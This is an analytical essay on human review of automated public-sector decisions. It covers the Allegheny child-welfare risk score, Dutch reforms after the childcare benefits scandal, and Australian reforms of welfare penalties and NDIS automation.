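The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county introduced a risk score to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. The fault fed some wrong data into the calculation, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low.

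De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been and compared the corrected scores with what the staff did. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

The tool labelled the most serious cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Staff investigated only 66% of these cases, and the rate fell to 57% where the fault had caused the label. They were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong, even though disagreeing took extra effort.

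Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest they were right, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

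When the score was too high, there was no such clear difference except among the highest scores. Staff were good at finding danger the tool had missed, but less good at clearing families it had wrongly rated as dangerous. That bias is understandable in child protection, where overlooking an abused child is the worst mistake. The main victims of a fraud or debt detection system are the people it wrongly suspects, so the stronger result, on missed danger, may not carry over.

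The staff also corrected individual cases without discovering the fault that caused the errors. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can easily assume that a strange score is an isolated mistake. Someone has to compare many files, as Green's institutional oversight would require, to discover that the system keeps making the same mistake.

Later research in the county found that workers had also reduced racial bias in the tool's predictions by overriding them, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). They did so even though the county had told them very little about how the tool worked and they considered it unreliable. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but also cites contrary evidence, including a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

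### What helped reviewers

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves, so they had correct information even when the tool did not. They also had time to look at it, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers drew these explanations partly from talking to county staff, and could not test each one separately because the study looked back at decisions already made.

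The tool gave staff a score without any explanation. That and the studies in which explanations increased misplaced trust seem to count against the idea that a reviewer needs to see the reasons for a result. But explaining the model is different from giving the reviewer access to the evidence. Seeing both wage entries would help Tom spot the mistake in Ana's debt letter. A note that "reported income" contributed most to the result would be true, but it would probably reassure him instead.

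Earlier research in other settings, which De-Arteaga and colleagues review, also links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on automated advice. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. The effect presumably depends on what they are accountable for, since having to meet a weekly target like Tom's would tend to increase the bias.

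Training can reduce automation bias, but studies have found that the bias persists even when people are told to verify the system. Some experiments had better results when people recorded a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's suggestion. Green regards this as promising, and wants more research on requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval for overrides. Staff in Poland made very few overrides when they had to justify them, but staff in Allegheny made many even though some required approval, so such requirements alone evidently do not determine how often staff override the system. An agency could also ask for reasons when an official accepts a result, so that agreeing is not always the easier choice.

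The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test whether such data would help, but without it reviewers have little chance of learning which of their overrides were mistakes.

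It is unclear how long Allegheny's advantage could last. Its staff had years of practice reading the records without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. An agency could preserve some of that skill by having new staff decide a share of their cases before they see the score.

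## The Netherlands after the scandal, 2020 to 2026

A reviewer who spots a mistake also needs the authority to correct it. In 2014 a Dutch caseworker who could see that a parent was honest still had to reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit over a missing €300. From late 2019 the Netherlands gave officials and judges more room to depart from such rules in individual cases. It also introduced a register, impact assessments and a supervisor for algorithms, which mostly made the systems more visible. The compensation scheme let officials give parents the benefit of the doubt, but thousands of parents were still waiting for a final settlement in December 2026.

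### Softer rules and stricter judges

Of the reforms, proportionate recovery, which the cabinet introduced in December 2019, helped the most in ordinary cases. The parent with €300 missing now owes about €270 instead of €9,000. The normal calculation produces the smaller debt, so she does not need a sympathetic official to reduce it.

The hardship clause is for people for whom the normal calculation still produces an unjust result. Parliament added it in 2020, sixteen years after the Council of State's advisers had recommended one. It lets the benefits department override certain rules where they would cause serious unfairness, but somebody has to notice the hardship first. Ministerie van Financiën (2026), in a letter of 6 July, put the department's workload for the year at 8.3 million benefits for more than six million households, worth about €22 billion. Most of those decisions will never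 reach an official who could use the clause. New decision letters that show how the department calculated a benefit should help some people recognise that they have a case.

In February 2022, the Council of State's judicial division changed how it reviews government decisions, in a case about homes that the mayor of Harderwijk had closed because of drugs. Previously, it had generally asked only whether an authority could reasonably have weighed the interests as it did. It now asks whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced, and looks more closely when the consequences are serious or a fundamental right is at stake.

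This helps most where the law leaves the agency a choice. The Dutch constitution still prevents judges from striking down an act of parliament that dictates the result. In March 2023 the division held that a judge can set such a rule aside in a particular case only if there are special circumstances that the legislature did not take into account. A family could therefore still lose if parliament had foreseen and accepted the harshness of a rule.

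A bill to strengthen citizens' protection in general administrative law is meant to go further, partly by giving people a right to correct mistakes. Progress has been slow. In a committee debate on 11 December 2025, ministers promised parliament an update, which came the following June. Heerma (2026), the interior minister, wrote that agencies' feasibility tests and responses to a public consultation were reasons to revise important parts of the bill and bring it into force in stages, but gave no date. The agencies' objections may be sound, since people gain little from a right that an agency lacks the staff to honour. But a similar argument kept the hardship clause out of the childcare law in 2005.

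A narrower bill, on social security enforcement, has moved faster. The lower house passed it on 2 July 2026 and sent it to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Its stated purpose is to allow "more fitting" enforcement. The agency that runs work-related benefits had asked for something similar after the 2024 parliamentary report, saying that strict fraud rules had had exceptionally hard consequences and that its staff needed more scope to follow the spirit of the law (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*).

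### The register, the assessments and the fines

The first major ruling against a Dutch welfare algorithm came in February 2020, before most of these reforms, when the Hague District Court stopped System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI pooled data on people's work, benefits and taxes to flag possible fraud, and the authorities had used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private and family life.

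The government then concentrated on transparency. In 2021 researchers at Utrecht University produced a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, a set of questions for agencies to work through before using a system. In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which agencies describe their algorithms, including the part that people play. A journalist or lawyer can learn from an entry that a system exists, which parents in the childcare scandal had no easy way to discover. But if an agency writes that an employee takes the final decision, readers cannot tell how often the employee rejects the computer's result.

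The government had promised to make both measures compulsory, but the register opened with no legal duty to use it. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* counts the measures as important wins but doubts that they address the cause. It argues that politicians still treated people on low incomes and immigrants as suspects, while wealthier tax evaders faced no comparable digital scrutiny. It cites as evidence a bill, nicknamed "Super-SyRI", that would let public and private bodies analyse even more data than SyRI had.

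The assessments also have a more practical weakness. In the childcare scandal, managers carried on despite warnings from people such as Sandra Palmen. A carefully completed assessment can have just as little effect unless someone outside the agency can stop the project.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data in childcare benefit. In April 2022 it imposed a further €3.7 million fine for a fraud blacklist that held the names of about 270,000 people. The fines publicly established that the tax administration had broken the law, but they came years after the harm, moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another, and did not reduce any parent's debt.

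In 2023 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also became the coordinator of algorithm supervision. The coalition agreement had called for a watchdog to check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2022) set the first year's extra budget at €1 million, a small sum for overseeing a whole country. Much of the new work has consisted of mapping risks, as in the authority's *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), and parents cannot appeal to the coordinator to contest a wrong debt.

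### What the regulator means by meaningful intervention

In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised the government on when agencies may let software choose whom to check (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The regulator concluded that an agency needs no special legislation for this if it examines and addresses the risk of discrimination beforehand, repeats the examination periodically, and arranges "meaningful human intervention" before the selection has any consequences for the person.

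The benefits department used to withhold a parent's new payment while an official examined a flagged application. As the regulator reads the last condition, the department would now need a separate legal basis for such a suspension, or would have to keep paying during the check.

The regulator has applied the same conditions to the tax administration and asked it for a plan in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*. Some legal scholars have resisted the advice. Members of parliament questioned the government about an article by Fatma Çapkurt on whether European privacy and human rights law allows profiling without specific legislation. Van Marum and Struycken (2025) answered for the cabinet.

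"Meaningful" remained vague until July 2025, when the regulator published practical guidance, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance arranges its questions under four headings:

- **People:** whether reviewers have the knowledge to assess a result and the authority to depart from it.
- **Technology and design:** whether the screen gives reviewers the information they need, without steering them towards agreement.
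- **Process:** whether they step in at the right moment and have enough time.
- **Governance:** who is responsible, and how the organisation trains its reviewers and checks that their intervention works.

Unlike the European guidelines of 2018, this covers time pressure. Tom has ninety seconds for each debt letter, so he would fail under the third heading. A caseworker who saw a Dutch risk score without the indicators behind it would have trouble under the second heading.

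But the document is an aid for organisations, not a new law, and like the AI Act it does not change benefit law.

### DUO and the students who lived near their parents

The student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), pays a higher grant to students who live away from home. From 2012 it used a rules-based risk profile to find students who had registered at another address but lived with their parents. Students got a higher risk score if they were young, attended vocational education rather than university, or had registered close to their parents' home. DUO staff then picked students for inspectors to visit at their registered address. A student who failed the check had to repay the extra grant, usually with a fine.

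The profile did not include origin, but students with a migration background more often attend vocational education and live near their parents. In June 2023 Dutch journalists published a survey of lawyers who had handled 376 of these disputes. The student had a migration background in 367 of them, almost 98%. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, so the figure cannot measure the bias in the selection. The disparity was still too large to ignore, and the education minister suspended the profile the same month.

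The consultancy PwC later found indirect discrimination in DUO's checks, and the minister apologised in March 2024. That November the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled the method discriminatory and unlawful. It found that DUO had checked more than 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022 partly on the basis of the profile. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 of them. Some may have claimed the higher grant dishonestly, but DUO had gathered its evidence by selecting students unlawfully.

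As with the childcare applicants, people reviewed the students' cases after the scoring and before any sanction. DUO's check was unusually thorough in some respects, since an employee chose each case and inspectors visited the student's home. It did not remove the bias, because each person in the chain looked only at students whom an earlier step had selected.

The timing also raises doubts about the reforms. The register opened almost two years after the cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, and DUO kept using its profile until journalists compared the lawyers' cases.

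### Amsterdam's model

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to build a better system, and spent years on safeguards for software that would pick out social assistance applications for a closer look. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The model, Smart Check, was trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out nationality and gender, chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and hired outside experts. A council that represents welfare recipients objected to the whole idea.

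The first version still flagged too many innocent applicants with a migration background. The developers gave the training cases different weights, and the bias largely disappeared on the old data. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also marked more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without being better at identifying those who warranted it. The city dropped the model that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

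The pilot showed that an assessment on paper is not enough, since the model had passed the tests on old data. A single pilot cannot prove that a fair fraud model is impossible. The pilot worked as a safeguard because the city had decided in advance what it would measure and was willing to give up the project. The alderman in charge had the power to end it, but caseworkers did not. Caseworkers went back to choosing which applicants to investigate, and people also have biases, which an agency must measure if it wants to know about them.

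### How the compensation operation decides

Parents could apply for redress until the end of 2023, and around 69,500 did. A dedicated organisation assessed each application with the parent and had decided nearly all of them by the end of 2025. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average payment after this assessment was €40,400. Nearly 14,000 parents objected to a rejection.

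Ministerie van Financiën (2026), in a letter of 3 July, lists five signs that officials had treated a parent with prejudice:

- they stopped the benefit without an individual assessment;
- they demanded too wide a range of documents;
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- they found a gap in the evidence and did not ask for the missing information;
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

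One sign or a combination can be enough, and the parent's own account always guides the assessment. This is nearly the opposite of the old procedure. If the department cannot show that it wrote to a parent before stopping the benefit, that can count in the parent's favour.

This generosity has become controversial. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC based its report on internal emails and memos and on seven sources who had worked closely on the assessments. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) repeats NRC's finding that senior officials and politicians ignored warnings, and that real victims waited longer as a result. The ministry calls the report incorrect and incomplete. It argues that old postal records can show that the department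 sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent answered.

Neither side can settle the size of the error without assessing everyone again, which the government has ruled out. It promised at the start that recognised parents would not have to go through the process twice, and they can keep the money. That is probably the right choice after what happened to them. However, the department now uses the postal records against parents who object or go to court.

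Parents whose losses exceed the first payment can claim additional damages. Since December 2025 they have had two main routes. At Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, parents tell their story and the foundation establishes the damage. On MijnHerstel, a government website, they select the kinds of damage they suffered, and officials apply standard amounts. A third route, for losses that the standard amounts do not cover, requires parents to show that both the size of the loss and its link to the benefit dispute are plausible. After a decade, someone who lost a business may find this hard to do.

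### The wait for a final settlement

Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now responsible for all this, wrote the 2017 memo that recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents. Her difficulty is the number of cases. By 1 June 2026 parents had filed more than 20,000 claims for additional damages, and the ministry expected about 26,000. It estimated that without the new routes, the committee that used to handle these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years.

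The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 claims it had open in July would take two years even if no more arrived. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, yet four in five parents choose SGH. Parents at SGH waited 180 days before anyone took up their claim, according to a *Trouw* report cited in Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

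Parents may have good reason to prefer the slower route. Jurgen Deceuninck, who gave evidence to the parliamentary inquiry with his wife Gerda, complained to Dutch media that whenever something happens, the authorities arrive with a questionnaire full of tick boxes. The couple's trouble began when Gerda claimed for an extra thirty minutes of childcare to make up for claiming too little in an earlier week. With penalties, the debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000. Their two daughters went into care. The girls were still in a foster home in early 2024, and both had returned by September 2026, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Other families were angry that month because the government had promised to reassess all the files on children whom courts had removed, but would not do so for the time being.

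In a letter of 12 October, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen said slow progress on both objections and damages claims was putting pressure on the target. Two days later members of parliament told her to come up with concrete steps, and she replied that she was already doing what they suggested. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government was by then expected to miss the target, and that Palmen said a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. That is roughly €100,000 for every person who applied, including those who were turned down, though the total also covers debts, help for children and running the scheme.

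The courts have tried to speed things up, with little success. A parent whose decision is overdue can ask a judge to set a deadline, with a penalty for each day the department misses it. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen conceded that the system had been unable to cope with so many parents and had therefore not complied with the law. On 2 December the court went further and found that it could not set a realistic deadline for damages decisions, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). The court will keep setting a standard deadline of two weeks, although everyone involved knows the department will often miss it.

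Judges have had more effect on what the department must disclose and pay for. On 25 November the Council of State ordered it to provide more information in cases where it had refused compensation to parents who suspect it gave them the "intent or gross negligence" label (Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026)). The same day, Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reported that the Hague District Court had held the state liable for the harm to one parent's children, who had brought the case themselves.

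## Australia's unfinished reform of automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, although its government agreed in 2023 to consider one. While that work continued, Parliament allowed computers to make evaluative judgements in the disability support scheme. Only the head of the agency that runs the scheme has a new power to replace a computer's decision, whereas Dutch officials had gained some room to depart from harsh rules. In October 2026 the employment department resumed some of the welfare penalties it had paused over doubts about their legality.

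### A framework still under consideration

In November 2023 the government accepted both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation, which were to consider a legal framework and a body to audit systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on the framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The department received 41 submissions and held eight roundtables. Only 20 people answered its online survey. Seventeen of them thought it very important that a human can fix a computer's error, and none wanted looser rules for computers than for people.

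Twenty answers are too few to represent the country, but the submissions and meetings produced similar views. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), a summary published that August, reports support for clear ways for a human to step in, including to replace incorrect decisions. The summary contained no proposals, and the department said only that it was considering the feedback.

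In July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). By September the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting.

The delay matters because agencies keep building automated systems. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, argue that without a general law, each agency writes its own rules and may ask Parliament for legal authority only once a system is well advanced. The 46 existing clauses that let computers make decisions lack consistent safeguards, and many have none.

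The government moved faster to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a bill that gave investigators remote access to agencies' records and made it an offence for public servants to withhold reasonable help. The bill excludes access that would put the security of electronic records at unacceptable risk. The government also provided A$2.3 million over four years, mainly for the team that handles complaints. With such powers in 2017, the Ombudsman could have looked for the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt instead of waiting for Social Services to hand it over.

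The Ombudsman also updated its voluntary better-practice guide on automated decisions in March 2025. Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, says in the policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that it is unclear whether any agency follows the guide.

### An AI policy for systems that are mostly not AI

The Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, whose latest version dates from December 2025, requires agencies to keep an internal register of the ways they use AI and to explain that use in general terms. They must also assess the impact of an AI tool before they use it, name an official accountable for it, and have a process for reporting incidents.

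None of these duties applies to software that only follows fixed rules. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which takes no AI, so an agency could build the same system again without having to register it or assess its impact under the policy. The policy does not cover the aged care algorithm either. Chaney points out that most automated decision-making in government does not use AI, so the policy does not apply to most of it. She also cites research suggesting that some agencies do not comply even where the policy does apply.

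Agencies can also dispute what counts as automation. When journalists reported on a new tool for assessing disability support, a spokesperson for the responsible agency said it was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues answer that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

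A privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026 applies to any computer program, whether or not it counts as AI, that uses personal information to make decisions likely to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. According to Pollock, privacy policies will have to describe the types of decisions these programs make and the kinds of personal information they use. The rule would not give people a new way to get a decision changed.

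### Kate Chaney's bill

Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would create a single set of rules for federal agencies, with a public register of automated systems, a duty to tell people when a computer has determined an outcome, a right to fast review, and human override of high-risk decisions. The Ombudsman would oversee the register. At least 23 agencies use automated decision-making, but only four say so explicitly on their websites, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

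Her policy paper of March 2026, on which she based the bill, covers rules-based software as well as AI and proposes stricter safeguards for riskier decisions. A decision could be high-risk if it seriously affects someone's rights (for example, by cancelling a welfare payment), is complex, or has little human oversight. An official would have to check such a decision and could override or change it. If the person affected still disagreed, a tribunal could make the decision again manually and would not have to use the same program. Some low-risk decisions might carry no right of review, which would keep agencies from being overwhelmed by appeals.

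The paper also calls for agencies to publish how each system works, including the weights it gives to different factors and the results of pre-launch tests. It allows some exceptions, such as where publication would help people cheat.

The override goes further than the Royal Commission, which did not recommend that a person check each automated decision. The override would have given the Arkansas nurses the power they lacked, but it would do less for Tom, who could have full power to cancel a debt letter and still have only ninety seconds to read it. The paper's proposals for regular testing and an independent overseer are therefore important for finding out whether the checks were working.

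Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that the government's late changes in aged care do nothing to prevent the same problems in disability support or at Centrelink. It also cites her survey of 761 people in her electorate, more than 80% of whom were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to make decisions about them. People who answer a politician's survey on this subject may be more worried about it than most.

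Chaney will probably not get the government's votes, since ministers are working on a framework of their own. Michelle Rowland, the Attorney-General, explained through a spokesperson that consultation was continuing so that the result would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Consulting first has some merit, because one law would have to suit everything from Medicare rebates to visas, and a compulsory check in the wrong place could hold up payments people need. But in May 2026, before its framework was ready, the government asked Parliament to authorise more automation in the disability scheme.

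### How job seekers lost their payments

People who receive unemployment payments and are able to work must meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises those who do not. They can get a demerit point for missing an obligation, and enough points put them in a "penalty zone", where they can lose part or all of their payment. In *Another big little Targeted Compliance Framework crisis*, Casey describes complex rules under which computers calculate most suspensions and demerit points.

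A suspension holds back a person's payment, and the person must then reconnect with employment services or give a valid reason. If they do neither within four weeks of being told to, the department can cancel the payment. Refusing a suitable job, or accepting one and not starting, can also lead to suspension and then cancellation.

Suppose Daniel misses an appointment because he is in hospital, and he is too ill to check the online account where the notice is sent. After four weeks, his record looks the same as that of someone who ignored the notice. A program that counts the days cannot detect the difference, but an official might learn of it by telephoning him.

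The employment department began pausing some penalties in 2024 because of faults in the computer system and failures to apply the law. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department and Services Australia had acted "contrary to the law" when they cancelled payments, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The Ombudsman thought the effect on vulnerable people might have been "catastrophic". The Ombudsman's report, subtitled *when the law is changed but the system isn't*, described a weakness that the Royal Commission had already identified in Robodebt.

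The Ombudsman also found that the department still had no Digital Protections Framework, three years after a 2022 Act required its Secretary to establish one. The framework is meant to be a safeguard that sets rules for using technology in employment services.

The number of people who lost money unlawfully is unclear. In March 2025 ACOSS, the council of welfare organisations that had warned the government about Robodebt in 2016, said at least 10,000 people might have received unlawful or invalid penalties. The pause did not cover every penalty, and in August ACOSS reported that hundreds of thousands of people were still having payments suspended each quarter.

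The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, concluded from it that decisions could rest on incomplete information, and that the result depended most on how well a person could argue their own case. The group also pointed to the high share of incorrect decisions that were later overturned, and to how rarely employment service providers faced consequences for bad decisions. An official who asked the right questions before deciding would have helped a person more than a reversal after they had missed rent.

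### Penalties return before the safeguard

Duggan (2026), the department's Secretary, announced in August that two penalties would resume if testing succeeded (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). On 26 October the department resumed suspending payments to people who refused work and cancelling payments to people who failed to reconnect within four weeks.

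The other paused penalties, which cover persistent failures, some cancellations for refusing work, and unemployment failures, should return in early 2027. Duggan is holding them back until the department has what the statement calls "enhanced human decision making". The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process, and discretion where the law requires it. This could be a substantial reform if officials have time to find out why somebody like Daniel did not respond, but it will add very little if they only confirm that four weeks have passed.

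The department says it has made the necessary changes to its computer systems and improved its guidance and training. Advocates quoted in Brookes's *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026) object that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) opposed the return altogether.

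The critics have a strong point about timing, because the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations brought back cancellations before it had finished the Digital Protections Framework, the safeguard that Parliament had required in 2022. Its *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2026) shows that the department consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses after the penalties had resumed.

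People who lost payments through incorrect cancellations can apply for compensation for financial or other losses. In October 2026, the department began sending invitations to those most likely to qualify, based on its records. The invitations should reach some people who would not otherwise have known to apply, although they still have to make a claim.

### The disability bill as introduced

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and costs more than A$50 billion a year. The government introduced a bill to change it on 14 May 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). Most of the bill dealt with eligibility, spending and fraud, but one part let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computers to make decisions.

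That part expressly included "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement, and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that openly authorised computers to exercise discretion. Jobberns and Guihot read section 6A of the social security law, which is broadly worded, as giving that authority, but the section does not mention discretion.

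The computer applies fixed rules, which the chief executive must first publish in a document called a standard operating procedure instrument. The document lists particular circumstances and the result that always follows from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case outside the list goes to a person. In an example from the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the computer could approve a request for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

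On this account, truly discretionary questions remain with people, and the requirement for a published list limits what computers can do. But the list also settles in advance questions that an officer would otherwise consider case by case. The Administrative Review Council warned about this fettering of discretion in 2004. Parliament can authorise it, but a person whose circumstances match a listed ground for refusal will still be refused, even if an officer who knew more would have found a reason to pay.

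The bill first applied these powers to claims, payments and the way existing plans group different kinds of support. The minister could add other parts of the scheme later through an instrument that Parliament can disallow. Where a decision involved judgement, the minister only had to be satisfied that automating it was appropriate. Brennan and colleagues argued that this could in theory lead to the whole scheme being automated.

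### What Parliament changed

According to AFDO's *Securing the NDIS for Future Generations Bill* (2026), a paper by a federation of disability organisations, everyone who appeared at the Senate committee's public hearings thought the bill should not proceed in its existing form. The APS's *NDIS Bill passing the Senate* reports that the committee's majority nevertheless made only one recommendation, to pass the bill.

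Parliament amended the bill heavily but changed little in the automation provisions. On 1 July the House of Representatives added a requirement that the chief executive publish each proposed instrument seven days before making it. That gives disability groups time to read the rules but little time to get a bad one changed. The House also added an independent review of the whole law, due in 2029 according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The reviewer must consider rights of review and appeal, but the list of topics does not include automation.

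Brennan and colleagues had wanted Parliament to go much further by keeping computers from exercising discretion except where the result clearly benefited the person, removing the minister's power to add new areas, and letting ordinary staff replace wrong decisions. The Senate's amendments of 18 August did not change the automation provisions, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). abilityNEWS's *The end of the NDIS* reported that Senator David Pocock still considered those provisions unacceptable.

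The Act became law on 20 August. Like the bill, it lets computers exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements under rules that the chief executive sets in advance.

One of the Senate's changes reflects a lesson from Robodebt. The agency must now tell people that they have a debt and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. The department gave Erin no comparable explanation of how it had calculated her debt.

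### Who can change a computer's decision

Staff still decide the cases that the rules send to them. When the computer has already decided, only the chief executive can use the Act's new power to replace the result with a "correct or preferable" one. The Act forbids the chief executive to delegate any of the powers over automation, and according to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, they are the only powers of the office with such a ban. The government's reason is that the person who authorises a system should answer for it.

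That is a good reason to let only the chief executive decide what to automate, but a weaker reason to let only the chief executive correct each mistake. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. If the computer got one in a thousand wrong, the chief executive would have 660 mistakes to correct daily, which would take 55 hours at five minutes each. Some people could fix a typing error by submitting a corrected claim, but that would not help if the rule itself was wrong for them.

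The chief executive can backdate a correction to the day of the original decision, so a person need not lose money because the correction took time. But Brennan and colleagues note that the chief executive does not have to consider every request. The annual report must describe the kinds of decisions the computer got wrong and the kinds the chief executive replaced, but it need not give the number of errors. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a small number of corrections is a good sign.

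Existing rights of review remain, but the Act creates no new right of merits review. A person who could have challenged a decision made by an official can challenge the same decision made by a computer, and the Administrative Review Tribunal can still remake it.

Computers are also used in some processes that the law does not treat as decisions. From February 2027 the agency will automatically renew many plans when they end, and the new plans will include any budget cuts that apply. The memorandum treats renewal as an automatic effect of the law, so it does not need authority under the automation provisions and is not covered by their notification and reporting duties. A participant whose circumstances have changed can request a reassessment. If the agency does not answer within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, and the person can then seek review.

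### New plans from April 2027

The largest question is what people will be able to change when the NDIS moves to a new way of planning in April 2027. An assessor will record a person's needs using a tool called I-CAN, and a method set out in the scheme's rules will turn the results into a budget. The NDIS (2026) tells participants that people will continue to make complex or discretionary decisions, "such as on plans".

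But a person can approve a plan without having any say over its budget. According to press reports cited by Brennan and colleagues, staff will lose the power to amend the budget and will only be able to request a new assessment with different inputs. The agency may not even need the new automation powers, which are not required for a program that only performs calculations for a human decision-maker.

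The tribunal could face the same limit. Government consultation papers from January 2026 treated the assessment as an input to the plan, not as a separately reviewable decision. Under that approach, the tribunal could no longer change a budget directly and could only order another assessment. In 2024–25, the agency's decision changed in 73% of NDIS cases at the tribunal. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so the figure does not mean that 73% of all plans are wrong.

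Suppose the method provides A$40,000 a year for one level of daily support and A$60,000 for the next. Mei's assessment puts her at the lower level, but because she has an unusual combination of disabilities, the support she needs costs A$52,000. A new assessment can fix an answer that the assessor recorded wrongly, but if every answer was right, it will produce A$40,000 again, whether a member of staff or the tribunal orders it. The Act expressly allows the method to provide less than a support actually costs.

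This is input correction, and it would leave Mei's assessor in much the same position as the nurses in Arkansas.

### Consistency, cost and individual need

The government has a serious case for standard methods. A 2023 independent review of the NDIS recommended a more consistent approach to eligibility and a fairer way of setting budgets. When planners have wide discretion, two people with similar needs can receive different amounts, and the one who argues better may get more. The Antipoverty Centre complained of the same kind of unfairness in job seekers' penalties. People also could not process 660,000 claims a day by hand.

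Cost is the other reason. In January 2026 the federal, state and territory governments agreed to cut the scheme's annual growth to 5 or 6%, or lower. The May budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years from the cuts, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). A budget that follows a formula is easier to forecast than one that thousands of staff can increase. The government also argues that the scheme will not last for the people who rely on it unless costs are controlled.

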